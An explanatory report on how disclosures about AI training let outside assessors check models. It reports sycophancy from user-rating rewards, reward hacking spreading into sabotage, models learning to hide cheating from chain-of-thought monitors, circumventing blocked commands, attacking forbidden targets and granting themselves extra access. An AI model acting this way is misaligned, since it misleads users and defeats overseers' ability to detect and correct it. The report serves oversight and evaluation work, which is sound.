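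Moonshot, a Chinese developer, has since reported that it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that it also tested a version trained with that material left in. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the version with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, and the released version solved 81%. Removing the material therefore doubled the share of tasks the model failed. But the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%, so the released version is still much better at hacking.

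Outsiders could not have made this comparison, because Moonshot released only the version with the cuts. They also lack some details needed to interpret it. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the source is a launch post rather than a technical report, and that the new model differs from K3 mainly in its post-training. If Moonshot cut only post-training data, the model may still have whatever K3 learned about hacking in pre-training. In that case, O'Brien's results might be a poor guide to how easily someone could restore the lost skill, because they come from filtering the data from the start.

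### Traits that pass through synthetic data

When one model generates training data for another, an accurate description of the data's content can still leave out something important. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported that a model could pass on a preference through data that never mentioned it, an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used much the same design with open-weight models.

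Researchers told one model, the "teacher", that it loved a particular animal, and had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They threw out any reply that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000 examples. Then they trained a "student", which began as an ordinary copy of the same model, on the numbers alone. They asked the student about its favourite animal using 50 different prompts, 100 times each.

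Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before it was trained on numbers generated by a teacher model instructed to love wolves. Afterward, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of its answers when the team used Qwen's default system prompt in both training and testing. The figure reached 97.9% with a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT instead. A developer could have truthfully described the data as "lists of three-digit numbers", which would have given an assessor no reason to ask about wolves. A report that also named the teacher and included its instructions would have provided that reason.

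Mentioning wolves is harmless, but the same route might carry a worse trait. How worried an assessor should be depends on how common the effect is, and Nief and colleagues found it fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, which saves computing resources by training a small add-on instead of the original weights. With Qwen's default system prompt and a very small add-on, the student hardly mentioned wolves. The effect peaked at a medium size, weakened with larger add-ons, and disappeared when the team trained all the weights. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training did so in only 12.9% without it. Meta's Llama 3.1 didn't show the effect.

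This makes subliminal learning less likely to be a problem for a developer that trains all the weights of a large model. But Cloud and colleagues also found it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI hasn't published how that service works. The risk probably matters most when a company trains a model on the output of a closely related model.

A student can also learn its teacher's visible mistakes and opinions, which is a more ordinary reason to name the generating model. The Olmo team had this risk in mind when it filtered text written by Chinese models. An assessor who knows the teacher can look up its known faults and test the student for them. With OpenAI's EU summary for Astra, an assessor can do this only for the teachers the summary names.

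### Tracing an answer to its possible sources

With full access to the training data, an assessor can also take something the model wrote and look for where the model might have learned it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that does this for earlier Olmo models. The tool searches 3.2 billion documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds.

The search is fast because the team sorted the training text in advance, like the entries in a dictionary. The tool finds the longest passages in the model's answer that also appear word for word in the data. It keeps the most distinctive ones, giving priority to long passages with unusual words, and retrieves up to ten documents containing each one. It ranks the documents by how closely they relate to the whole conversation.

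In one example, a model wrote that the Space Needle in Seattle was built for the 1962 World Fair. The tool found the same words in the training data. For most such documents, it also links to the original web page, so a reader can judge whether the source is reliable. In another example, the model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and the tool found the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" in fan fiction about hobbits. The tool also found a step from the model's solution to a competition mathematics problem, word for word, in its post-training data. An assessor might wonder how much of the solution the model had worked out for itself.

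Suppose a health chatbot built on a model with public training data recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. An investigator could search the training data for the chatbot's sentence and might find it in an old forum post. The developer could then remove the post and look for others like it. For a closed model, the investigator could search the web for the same sentence, but wouldn't know whether the developer had trained the model on any of the pages.

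OLMoTrace misses sources that the model has paraphrased. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a similar problem with code. When the researchers renamed variables, OLMoTrace could still match short fragments, but for longer ones it often failed to rank the true source first. If a model copied a programmer's code but renamed the variables, the programmer might search for the code and wrongly conclude that the model's developer had never trained on it.

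A match between a model's answer and a training document doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, as Liu and colleagues warn. The model may have learned the same fact from thousands of other pages. The most direct test is to retrain the model without the suspected documents and compare the two versions, as O'Brien and colleagues did with biology documents. Few outside assessors could afford to do that with a frontier model, even if its developer gave them all the data.

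## What reports on training methods and design decisions let an assessor do

Two developers could start from the same training data and still produce models that behave differently, because each decides what to reward, what instructions to give during training and how to test the result. An assessor who knows these decisions can choose better tests and judge how far to trust the developer's own scores.

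| Decision | What a report would state | Question for an assessor | Result it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward signals | Each signal and its weight | Did training reward pleasing the user? | High ratings from users |
| Instructions during training | Their wording, and how often the model cheated | Does bad behaviour return under similar wording? | Good behaviour on ordinary prompts |
| Use of reasoning text | Which graders could see it | Could the model have learned to leave things out? | A low rate of flagged reasoning |
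| Treatment of refusals | How they count, with the raw figures | Is the model unable to answer, or unwilling? | A score just above or below a danger threshold |
| Training tasks that resemble tests | Which tests the developer wrote after training | Has the model practised this? | A good score for safe behaviour |
| Model specification | Which parts the developer trained in, and how | Did training cause the behaviour? | A match between behaviour and specification |

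### The reward signal behind a flattering chatbot

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

Outsiders could see the chatbot's flattery but couldn't tell whether it came from new training, a new system prompt or the feature that remembers past conversations. Testing over several days might have misled them, because late on Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery while the updated model was still running. Someone who compared Saturday's answers with Monday morning's might have thought OpenAI had already replaced the model.

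OpenAI's first explanation for GPT-4o's sycophancy, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin". Three days later, OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which Willison compared to a good engineering report on a service failure.

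According to the longer account, OpenAI combines several reward signals, which cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. Among other changes, the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

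A simple example shows why the weights matter. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan, and the total reward for an answer is

$$R = (1-w)\,q + w\,u$$

where *q* is a score for quality, *u* is a score for how much users like the answer, and *w* is the weight on users' liking. An honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for liking. A flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If *w* is 0.2, the honest answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58. If *w* is 0.5, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60. The two scoring systems are the same, and only the weight has changed.

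If an assessor had known about the new signal before launch, an obvious test would have been to ask the model the same question several times, stating a different opinion each time, and check whether its answers changed to match. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk.

The assessor would also have given less weight to one of OpenAI's favourable results. Before launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials measure thumbs-up ratings, among other things, so OpenAI was partly testing the model on the kind of feedback it had used in training. This is similar to train-test overlap, because a model trained to please users will probably do well on a test of whether users are pleased. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched it because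 of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI didn't publish the weights or test a version trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and it described its explanation as an early assessment. Outsiders therefore know to ask about that data in later models, but not how much of the flattery it caused.

### Cheating that spreads beyond the task

Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing the task properly. For example, a model asked to fix a program might write code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. Anthropic's 2025 experiments on "natural emergent misalignment" suggest that the problem can spread beyond programming tasks. Models that learned to cheat on those tasks also began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage.

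When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in the exercise, it still cheated, but much less of the other misbehaviour followed. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. One explanation is that a model that cheats against instructions learns to act against people's wishes in general, while a model that has permission learns only to cheat in that exercise.

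An assessor who had only the reward code and the rate of cheating could therefore misjudge the risk. Two companies could have the same code and rate, but a one-sentence difference in the instructions could determine whether the cheating affected the rest of the model's behaviour.

An assessor who has the exact wording of the training instruction can also put it, or something close to it, into test prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide this kind of misbehaviour so that it appears only when something in the context triggers it. If inoculation has that effect on a model, the model might pass ordinary tests and then misbehave when a user's prompt resembles the training instruction.

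Anthropic now uses inoculation prompting as a backup in its commercial training. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to a limited group of customers in April 2026. Before training, the company checked its training tasks for ways to cheat, fixing many but missing some. It also ran a monitor during training, a key part of which reliably caught about 90% of the cheats in a realistic test set.

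The cheats it missed are more useful to an assessor than the 90% figure. In one, the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader model accepted it. In others, the model completed only the part of the task that would be graded. Another was missed because an inoculation prompt had described it as permissible, so the prompt's wording affected the measured rate of cheating as well as its consequences. An assessor could give Mythos Preview a task with ten requirements, tell it that a program will check four of them, and see how well it does the other six.

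Anthropic also reports that small changes to its normal training have not readily produced subtle or consistent misalignment. But the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 models, and the company accepts that the findings may not carry over to Mythos Preview because it is so much more capable.

### The same 2% with different meanings

Developers often run a second model, called a monitor, over a model's reasoning text to look for signs of misbehaviour. Suppose the monitor flags signs of cheating in 2% of tasks for each of two models, A and B. A's developer never let the reasoning text affect the reward, while B's developer gave a lower reward whenever the reasoning mentioned cheating. This penalty could have made B cheat less or mention cheating less, and either would lower the flagged rate.

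If *m* is the share of tasks in which a model cheats and *v* is the share of those in which its reasoning mentions the cheating, the flagged share is

$$f = m \times v$$

Two models, A and B, are each flagged for mentioning cheating in their reasoning in 2% of tasks. If A mentions its cheating 80% of the time, it cheats in 2.5% of tasks. If B has learned to mention its cheating only 20% of the time, it cheats in 10%. An assessor who learned that B's developer had penalised reasoning that mentions cheating would stop relying on the flagged rate and look for cheating in the finished work instead. B might be as honest as A, but the flagged rate can't show that.

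*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why reasoning text can be informative. In the usual kind of reinforcement learning, the reward depends only on the final answer, so the model is not rewarded for making its reasoning look good. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* compares the reasoning text to a private space where people can think without punishment. On hard tasks, the model also needs the text as working memory, because it can do only a limited number of steps in a row before it writes the next word.

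The second reason applies only to tasks that are hard enough. A model planning a long cyberattack would probably have to write down some of the plan, but it could skip a test or deliberately get a question wrong without writing anything. Training that discourages incriminating reasoning is therefore likely to matter most for simple misbehaviour.

Korbak and colleagues give several examples of how a developer can influence the reasoning text without grading it directly. Training the final answers to look good can change the reasoning too, because the same weights usually produce both. People who rate answers may see the reasoning and prefer answers whose reasoning looks pleasant. A developer may also use the reasoning to find and fix cheating in one training run after another, and end up with a model that cheats without showing it in the reasoning. Rewarding short reasoning can lead a model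 to leave out important steps.

A useful report would list each grader and what it had access to, any reward for brevity, and any reasoning from older models that the developer reused as training examples. A yes-or-no answer about whether the developer trained on reasoning text would leave out most of this. Korbak and colleagues also ask developers to publish tests of how well monitors can read a model's reasoning. If a developer chooses an architecture that makes the reasoning harder to read, they want it to document the decision in the system card.

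### Why GPT-6 Astra became harder to monitor

OpenAI did publish such tests for GPT-6 Astra, and reported a substantial decline from earlier models. In one test, it told models to write their reasoning in a particular way, such as alternating capital and small letters. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. A model with this much control over its reasoning text may also be able to keep incriminating information out of it.

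Astra can also do more without writing any reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute gave it competition mathematics problems that it had to answer immediately. Astra solved half of the problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached that success rate only on problems that take a person under four minutes. The institute warns that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data.

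OpenAI doesn't know why this happened. It doubts that direct grading of the reasoning was the cause, and is quite confident that changes to the architecture don't explain Astra's greater control. It found that this control increased during reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models. Most of the decline in what monitors could detect came from shorter reasoning, and the gap narrowed when the reasoning was longer. The card has no information on whether OpenAI rewarded brevity. An assessor would want to know this, and could ask for the same tests on checkpoints from before and after any such change.

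The architecture became public through the press. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass text through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation between one written word and the next. The card's section on data and training doesn't mention looped Transformers. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

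The decline affects how to interpret the results of OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, where Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. OpenAI based those flags on the models' reasoning text. If Astra's reasoning revealed misbehaviour, when it occurred, less than 47% as often as Sol's did (34 divided by 73), Astra would have misbehaved more than Sol. An outsider can't use OpenAI's measure of monitorability to correct the figures, because it combines missed cases with false alarms across different tasks.

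*Astra is hard to monitor* goes further and argues that the decline invalidates some key results in the card. That seems fair for results that depend on what the reasoning contains, such as how often Astra thought about contacting other AI agents. Results that can be established from a model's actions alone are more reliable. In one test, for example, OpenAI checked what the model did after a safety monitor blocked a command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of attempts, and Astra never did.

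### When graders saw the reasoning by mistake

Developers can also apply training pressure to reasoning text by accident. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos Preview. The error affected office tasks, tasks that involve using a computer's graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. It also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

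In a test where a model has to carry out a secret task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview's success rate on long reasoning rose from about 0% to 3.8%. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error contributed. Because Anthropic disclosed the error, an assessor can compare the model's reasoning on office tasks, where graders saw it, with its reasoning on programming tasks, where they apparently didn't. If the model hides more on the office tasks, the error is more likely to have contributed.

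The disclosure also let outsiders criticise the company's procedures. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that a separate error had already exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01% of samples. Redwood thinks that checking 100 random samples of what the graders received would probably have caught the later error. The arithmetic supports this, since such a check would miss an error affecting 8% of samples only about once in 4,000 tries. It would miss an error affecting 0.01% of samples 99% of the time.

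In that article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure, since the models often openly described their intention to misbehave. OpenAI later disclosed that some of its graders had also seen reasoning text. Even specialists had not discovered this from the models' behaviour.

OpenAI showed Redwood Research a draft of its investigation before publishing it. According to Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no easily measurable effect on the rewards, and the model's monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected stages. For another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI repeated the training without the error and got a similar score. The reviewer concluded that this evidence removed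 about 80% of the extra concern the error had raised.

The remaining concern is that the model could learn to stop making rare statements while its overall monitorability score stayed the same. This could happen if, for example, it mentioned a wish for power in one of every 1,000 affected attempts and the grader marked down only those. Whether the model could learn this depends on how much training took place. An error in 1.5% of attempts affects 150 attempts in a run of 10,000, but 150,000 in a run of 10 million. OpenAI withheld the scale of its reinforcement learning as commercially sensitive, so the reviewer couldn't settle the question.

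The review improved the public record. The reviewer had struggled to evaluate key claims in the draft, and OpenAI added answers to the most important questions before publishing. Redwood Research still found that the evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of presenting facts selectively.

### How to count a refusal

Design decisions also affect the tests. A model may refuse to answer questions that test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, so the developer has to decide how to score refusals. OpenAI counts them as successes in some of these tests, to get a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

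One of the tests for Astra had 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, and OpenAI's warning threshold was 80%. Astra scored 63.33% before the adjustment and 90% after it. These scores correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals or incomplete answers, and 6 wrong answers.

| Treatment of the 16 refusals | Calculation | Score | Against the 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
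| Count as wrong | 38 ÷ 60 | 63.3% | Below |
| Leave out | 38 ÷ 44 | 86.4% | Above |
| Count as right | 54 ÷ 60 | 90.0% | Above |

SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves refusals out of its scores. An assessor who compared those scores with OpenAI's without knowing this could mistake a difference in counting for a difference in the model.

OpenAI's choice is sensible if missing a dangerous capability is worse than overestimating one. The choice also mattered less than the table might suggest, because in OpenAI's other three tests of this kind, Astra was on the same side of the threshold with or without the adjustment. The company treats Astra as highly capable in biology as a precaution.

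However, the adjustment makes it harder to compare models over time. If a new model refuses more questions than the old one, its adjusted score can rise without any gain in knowledge. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra refused notably more often on some of these tests and attributes most of the large jumps in score to its safety training. An assessor tracking progress would need each model's counts of right answers, wrong answers and refusals.

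The card also lets an assessor ask for a test instead of relying on an assumption. For its higher danger threshold, OpenAI tested a "helpful-only" version of the model, which it had not trained to refuse. Running that version on the 60 questions would show how many of the 16 it could answer. The result might not be a perfect upper limit, because the helpful-only version scored slightly lower than Astra on one protein test.

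### Training on tasks that resemble the tests

Just as a developer can train a model on reworded test questions, it can train a model on situations that resemble its safety tests. Such safety training is often a good idea, because a model should be trained to behave safely, but a high score is then weaker evidence of how the model will behave in unfamiliar situations.

Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI added details about which tests it had written after training. In one of them, the model meets a barrier during a task, such as a message denying it access to a file. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of attempts and Astra in 19%. OpenAI wrote this test after Astra had finished training, so it can't have adjusted the training to fit the test. This makes the improvement more convincing.

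Another test gives the model an extremely difficult hacking exercise and plants a tempting target outside the permitted area. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra in none. OpenAI had not built training tasks to match this test, but it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. This suggests that Astra applied what it learned in training to a new setting. The result doesn't guarantee the same restraint elsewhere, and Astra did sometimes attack outside targets in the UK AI Security Institute's own simulations.

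Anthropic gives more detail about how it keeps training and testing apart for Mythos Preview. It reports that it built no copies or near-copies of its alignment tests for training, and that it removed public tests from its training data by searching for marker strings their makers had included. After early versions misbehaved during internal use, for example by giving themselves more access than they should have, Anthropic added training tasks that penalised such behaviour. It developed these tasks without repeatedly checking them against any test, and deliberately made them different from its tests.

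An assessor can use such an account to design a test that differs from both the training tasks and the company's own tests. If Anthropic's new tasks mostly involved computer permissions, the assessor might test whether the model also respects the limits of its authority when it negotiates a contract. To do this well, the assessor would need a description of the tasks, but some of the text about training in Anthropic's public report is redacted.

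### From a specification to a trained model

An assessor needs a report on training methods to establish whether and how a developer trained a model to follow its specification. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy while the company was adding a reward signal that probably encouraged it.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values when their instructions don't cover a situation. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), reports that the company acknowledged that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version and that it is exploring new ways to train them.

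To interpret a failed test, an assessor needs to know which rules the model was trained on. Suppose an assessor finds that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, breaks a rule that first appeared in October. OpenAI couldn't have trained Astra on that rule, so this isn't a training failure. It is less clear whether the same is true of GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November. To settle that, a report would have to state which version of the Model Spec OpenAI used, at which stage of training, and which parts of it had their own training examples.

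Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models, published in September 2026, is a simpler case. The company had not yet used the draft in training, so if a current Microsoft model follows it, that training can't be the reason. An assessor could test the current model as a baseline and repeat the tests once Microsoft has trained a model on the final version.

OpenAI says it teaches models to understand the Model Spec by having them work through a large and varied set of examples of how the principles apply, but it doesn't say how many examples there are or which principles they cover. The Apertus developers were more specific. They disclosed that only their smaller model had gone through a final training stage devoted to their charter. An assessor who knew this would test the two models separately and could compare them to estimate the stage's effect.

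Some parts of a specification can't be tested by asking the model questions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* notes that the Spec includes public commitments about the company's intentions in training and the limits it places on deployment. To confirm that a developer kept its commitments about training, an assessor needs evidence from the training itself.

The specification's examples are also an imperfect source of tests. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers, so they don't teach a reader or a model what to do in difficult cases. A model could pass every test based on them and still be unpredictable when two of the five values conflict. Knowing how OpenAI's graders score such conflicts would help, since they have to score one answer higher even where the document leaves the question open.

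### A public list of decisions

In most of these cases, outsiders learned about a decision because the developer chose to mention it or because something had gone wrong. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, proposes a more systematic approach, in which the AI Office would keep a public list of the points in a model's life where a developer has to make a value judgement, from identifying risks to monitoring the model after release. Developers would state what they decided at each point and the principles behind it, but the list would not prescribe what to decide.

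Under Annex XI of the AI Act, developers largely decide which design choices are "key" enough to document for regulators. Martino Lena similarly criticizes the Code of Practice for naming the stages at which developers must give an explanation but leaving them to define what is relevant. If all developers had to document the same list of design choices, the AI Office could compare companies on each choice and ask why one of them was an outlier.

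She gives three examples. The first is OpenAI's decision to count refusals as successes. She considers this a defensible choice about which kind of error to prefer, though nothing in the card distinguishes it from a technical detail. The second is the decision to release Astra although its reasoning had become harder to monitor. The third is Anthropic's decision not to give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, a few days before Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to hosting outside evaluators.

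One objection is that companies would give formulaic reasons. The proposal sets no standard for an adequate justification, so a developer could write "we balanced safety and usefulness" beside every item. This matters more for some items than for others.

An empty reason for how a company scores refusals would do little harm, because there are only a few options: count them as right, count them as wrong, leave them out, or test a version of the model that doesn't refuse. If every company had to choose one and publish the raw counts, an assessor could recalculate the scores and ignore the explanation.

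The release of Astra is a harder case, because outsiders mostly want to know the reason for it. OpenAI wrote that the model's underlying alignment is its main protection, and that it won't let monitoring decline further beyond a limit without new ways to show that models behave well in unfamiliar situations. It didn't publish the limit. A list that required only principles would probably produce the same statement again. If the list required the limit and the test used to measure it, outsiders could check the next model against OpenAI's own limit.

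A company could blame the schedule for its decision about outside access, and nobody outside could easily disprove it. The list would still record that explanation. Given once, it reveals very little, but a company that gave it for four models in a row would have trouble presenting it as bad luck.

The list would therefore work best if developers reported, for each entry, the option they chose, the main alternative and the results of testing both, and then added their reasons. This would suit choices such as the weight given to user ratings, where a developer can train or test more than one version. It would cost more for decisions made once in a very large training run, because testing the alternative could mean repeating the run, which few companies would do for a report.

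A list of decisions would also miss mistakes. Nobody at Anthropic decided to show the reasoning text to the reward code in 8% of episodes, so if asked about its principles on this, the company would have sincerely but wrongly answered that it avoids doing so. The AI Office would need to ask what the graders received and how the company had checked.

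## How assessors check a report, and the access they still need

A developer's account of its training can mislead by making a false claim, such as saying the developer used a licensed news archive when it didn't, or by leaving something out, such as a collection of pirated books. Assessors have several ways to catch a false claim, but from outside the company they can rarely catch an omission.

### False claims and omissions

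When a developer names a source that it used or excluded, an assessor knows which documents to look for. If the developer states that it excluded a particular pirate library, for example, the assessor can take books from that library and look for signs that the model was trained on them. But as Shen and colleagues point out, it is very difficult to verify that a developer has reported everything without knowing which data to test for.

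Questioning a model gives unreliable evidence of what it was trained on. A model may never reproduce a novel from its training data, so a failure to recite the novel proves little. A model that does recite the first page may have learned it from reviews. Other facts leave no trace in the model, such as whether people consented to the use of their data or how much the developer paid the workers who labelled it.

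Omissions about training methods are just as hard to find. Outsiders could test GPT-4o for flattery once they knew that OpenAI had rewarded it for high ratings from users. But nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI knew to ask whether the companies had mistakenly shown graders the models' reasoning text.

### Testing for a single document

Membership inference is an attempt to tell from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. The simplest method is to measure how well the model predicts the text, since models are usually better at predicting text they were trained on. But they are also better at predicting simple text, so a children's story may seem to have been in the training data even if it wasn't.

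Stronger methods correct for this with reference models, which the assessor trains to resemble the model under examination. Some of them see the text during training and the others don't. The assessor then measures the real model's prediction error on the text, *ℓ*, and asks which group it resembles more:

$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\ell \mid \text{text in the training data})}{p(\ell \mid \text{text not in the training data})}$$

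A high value of Λ suggests that the text was in the training data.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested membership inference on an unusually large scale, training more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They measured success as the chance that the method gives a higher score to a text from the training data than to one from outside it. Guessing would achieve 0.5. With 128 reference models, the method stayed below 0.7 for every model they trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data, and achieved only 0.553 for the largest. A result like that would give a novelist very little evidence to support a complaint to a regulator that a model was trained on their work.

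Repeated training text is easier to detect. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model with two passes over half of the data instead of one pass over all of it, the detection score rose from 0.620 to 0.744. An assessor might therefore more easily detect pages that a developer repeated, as the Olmo team did with its best pages.

A public report can help with this check, because the assessor needs to know the model's architecture and training set-up to build good reference models. But only a few companies could afford to train even one frontier model, let alone 128 copies. Cheaper methods that don't use reference models often do no better than guessing. Some studies reported success rates of about 0.8 for these methods, but their unseen examples were texts written after the model's cutoff date. A method can pick out such texts by signs of their date, such as a mention of the 2026 World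 Cup, without detecting whether the model was trained on them.

Results improve when an assessor combines evidence from many texts. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) pools weak signals from paragraphs to judge whether a document or a whole collection was in the training data, and reports the first successful membership inference on pre-trained language models. If paragraphs from the training data score 0.2 standard deviations higher on average than other paragraphs, one paragraph's score reveals almost nothing. But the average of 400 independent paragraphs varies only a twentieth as much, so the same gap equals four standard deviations of that average. Paragraphs by one author are not fully independent, so the true gain is smaller.

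A newspaper with a large archive could therefore have a reasonable case, if it can compare that archive with similar articles the developer can't have obtained, such as unpublished drafts. A blogger with only ten posts would probably have too little text to prove anything.

### Testing a dataset by its order

The questions in a published test set appear in a fixed order, which gives an assessor an extra clue. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023), Yonatan Oren and colleagues used that order to test whether a model had been trained on a whole set.

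The assessor gives the model the questions in their published order and records how likely the model rates the text. Then they shuffle the questions many times and record the same figure for each shuffled version. If the order of the questions is arbitrary, a model that never saw the set has no reason to prefer the published one. With *m* shuffles, of which *k* score at least as well as the published order, the probability of such a result by chance is at most

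$$p = \frac{1+k}{1+m}$$

If the model assigns a higher probability to the test questions in their published order than in any of 999 shuffled orders, *p* is 0.001. This is much better evidence than a membership score, because the assessor can state the risk of a false accusation. Oren and colleagues detected test sets of about 1,000 questions in the training data of a model with 1.4 billion parameters.

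The test has large gaps, though. It needs the probabilities that the model assigns to a text, which many companies don't reveal. It also works only if the developer trained on the questions in order. A developer that split up and shuffled the questions, or reworded them, would pass. The test would probably also have missed the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, since that kind of training rewards a model's answers and doesn't teach it to predict the questions.

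*Proving Membership in LLM Pretraining Data via Data Watermarks* (2024), by Johnny Tian-Zheng Wei and colleagues, proposes a similar tool for authors. They add a random string to their documents before publishing them, then check whether a model predicts that string better than other random strings. But the string has to appear many times, and the author has to add it before the developer collects the data.

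### Proof of training data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud propose that a developer who wants to prove what data it used keep a record during training and give it to a verifier. The record contains the data in the order it was used, the code, the settings and regular checkpoints of the model.

The verifier can first test each checkpoint on the data listed just before it. Models are temporarily better at predicting text they were just trained on, so if a developer lists documents it didn't use, that improvement will be missing. The verifier can also pick a few stretches of training, rerun them and compare the results with the next checkpoint. The match won't be exact because of small differences in how processors round numbers, so the verifier has to allow some tolerance.

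Omissions remain the harder problem, since a little undeclared data mixed into a large batch changes the result only slightly. Rerunning is also expensive. If a developer used undeclared data in 10 of 1,000 stretches of training, a verifier who reran 30 at random would have a 26% chance of picking at least one of those 10. The reruns would use 3% of the computing power of the original run, which costs a lot for a frontier model.

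None of the laws or bills described earlier requires such a record. A developer could easily publish one part of it, a cryptographic hash of the training files. This is a short code that does not reveal the files' contents but changes if anyone alters them. An auditor who received the files two years later could use the hash to confirm that they had not changed, but could not rule out that the developer had also trained on other files.

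### What a random sample can catch

Access to the data makes omissions much easier to find. If a share *p* of the training documents comes from undeclared sources, the chance that a random sample of *n* documents contains at least one of them is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 1% of the documents are undeclared, the chance that a random sample of 300 includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. One person could check 300 documents in a week or so. If 0.1% are undeclared, the assessor would need to sample about 3,000 documents for the same chance.

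The sample has to come from the data the developer used to train the model. If the developer prepares a separate copy for the audit, it can first remove files it doesn't want found. The assessor also has to recognise an undeclared document. A page with its web address attached is easy to compare with a list of sources, but a chapter of a novel in a plain text file may be harder to match. If the assessor recognises only half of the undeclared documents, the chance of catching at least one falls from 95% to about 78%.

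Sampling is also a poor way to find rare content. If 500 of Olmo 3's 9.7 billion web documents contained test questions, a sample of 300 would have about a 1 in 65,000 chance of including any of them. An assessor worried about a leaked test should search the whole dataset for it. Sampling is better for finding large sources that nobody thought to search for.

### Records, suppliers and insiders

Assessors can check some statements without examining the model or the data, because a company that buys data has contracts and invoices, and its suppliers know what they sold. Shen and colleagues expect that complaints from data workers, vendors and consumers may be needed even to start an investigation, because those people know when a published statement is wrong. For example, a firm that supplied 50,000 graded conversations would notice if the developer's report described all its human ratings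 as volunteer feedback.

Lawsuits can also make internal records public. In June 2025, a US federal judge ruling on a case brought by authors against Anthropic recorded that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. Membership inference could not have established this. It took a court with the power to demand documents, and even then the authors had to distinguish between what the company had downloaded and what it had used for training.

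Employees are the most likely to know about an omission. California's SB 53 mainly protects whistleblowers who report catastrophic risks, so an employee who reports a false training-data summary might have to rely on general employment law. In the EU, employees could report one through the AI Office's whistleblower tool. An employee can be wrong or know about only one dataset, so an assessor would still want the records.

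### A model with a hidden objective

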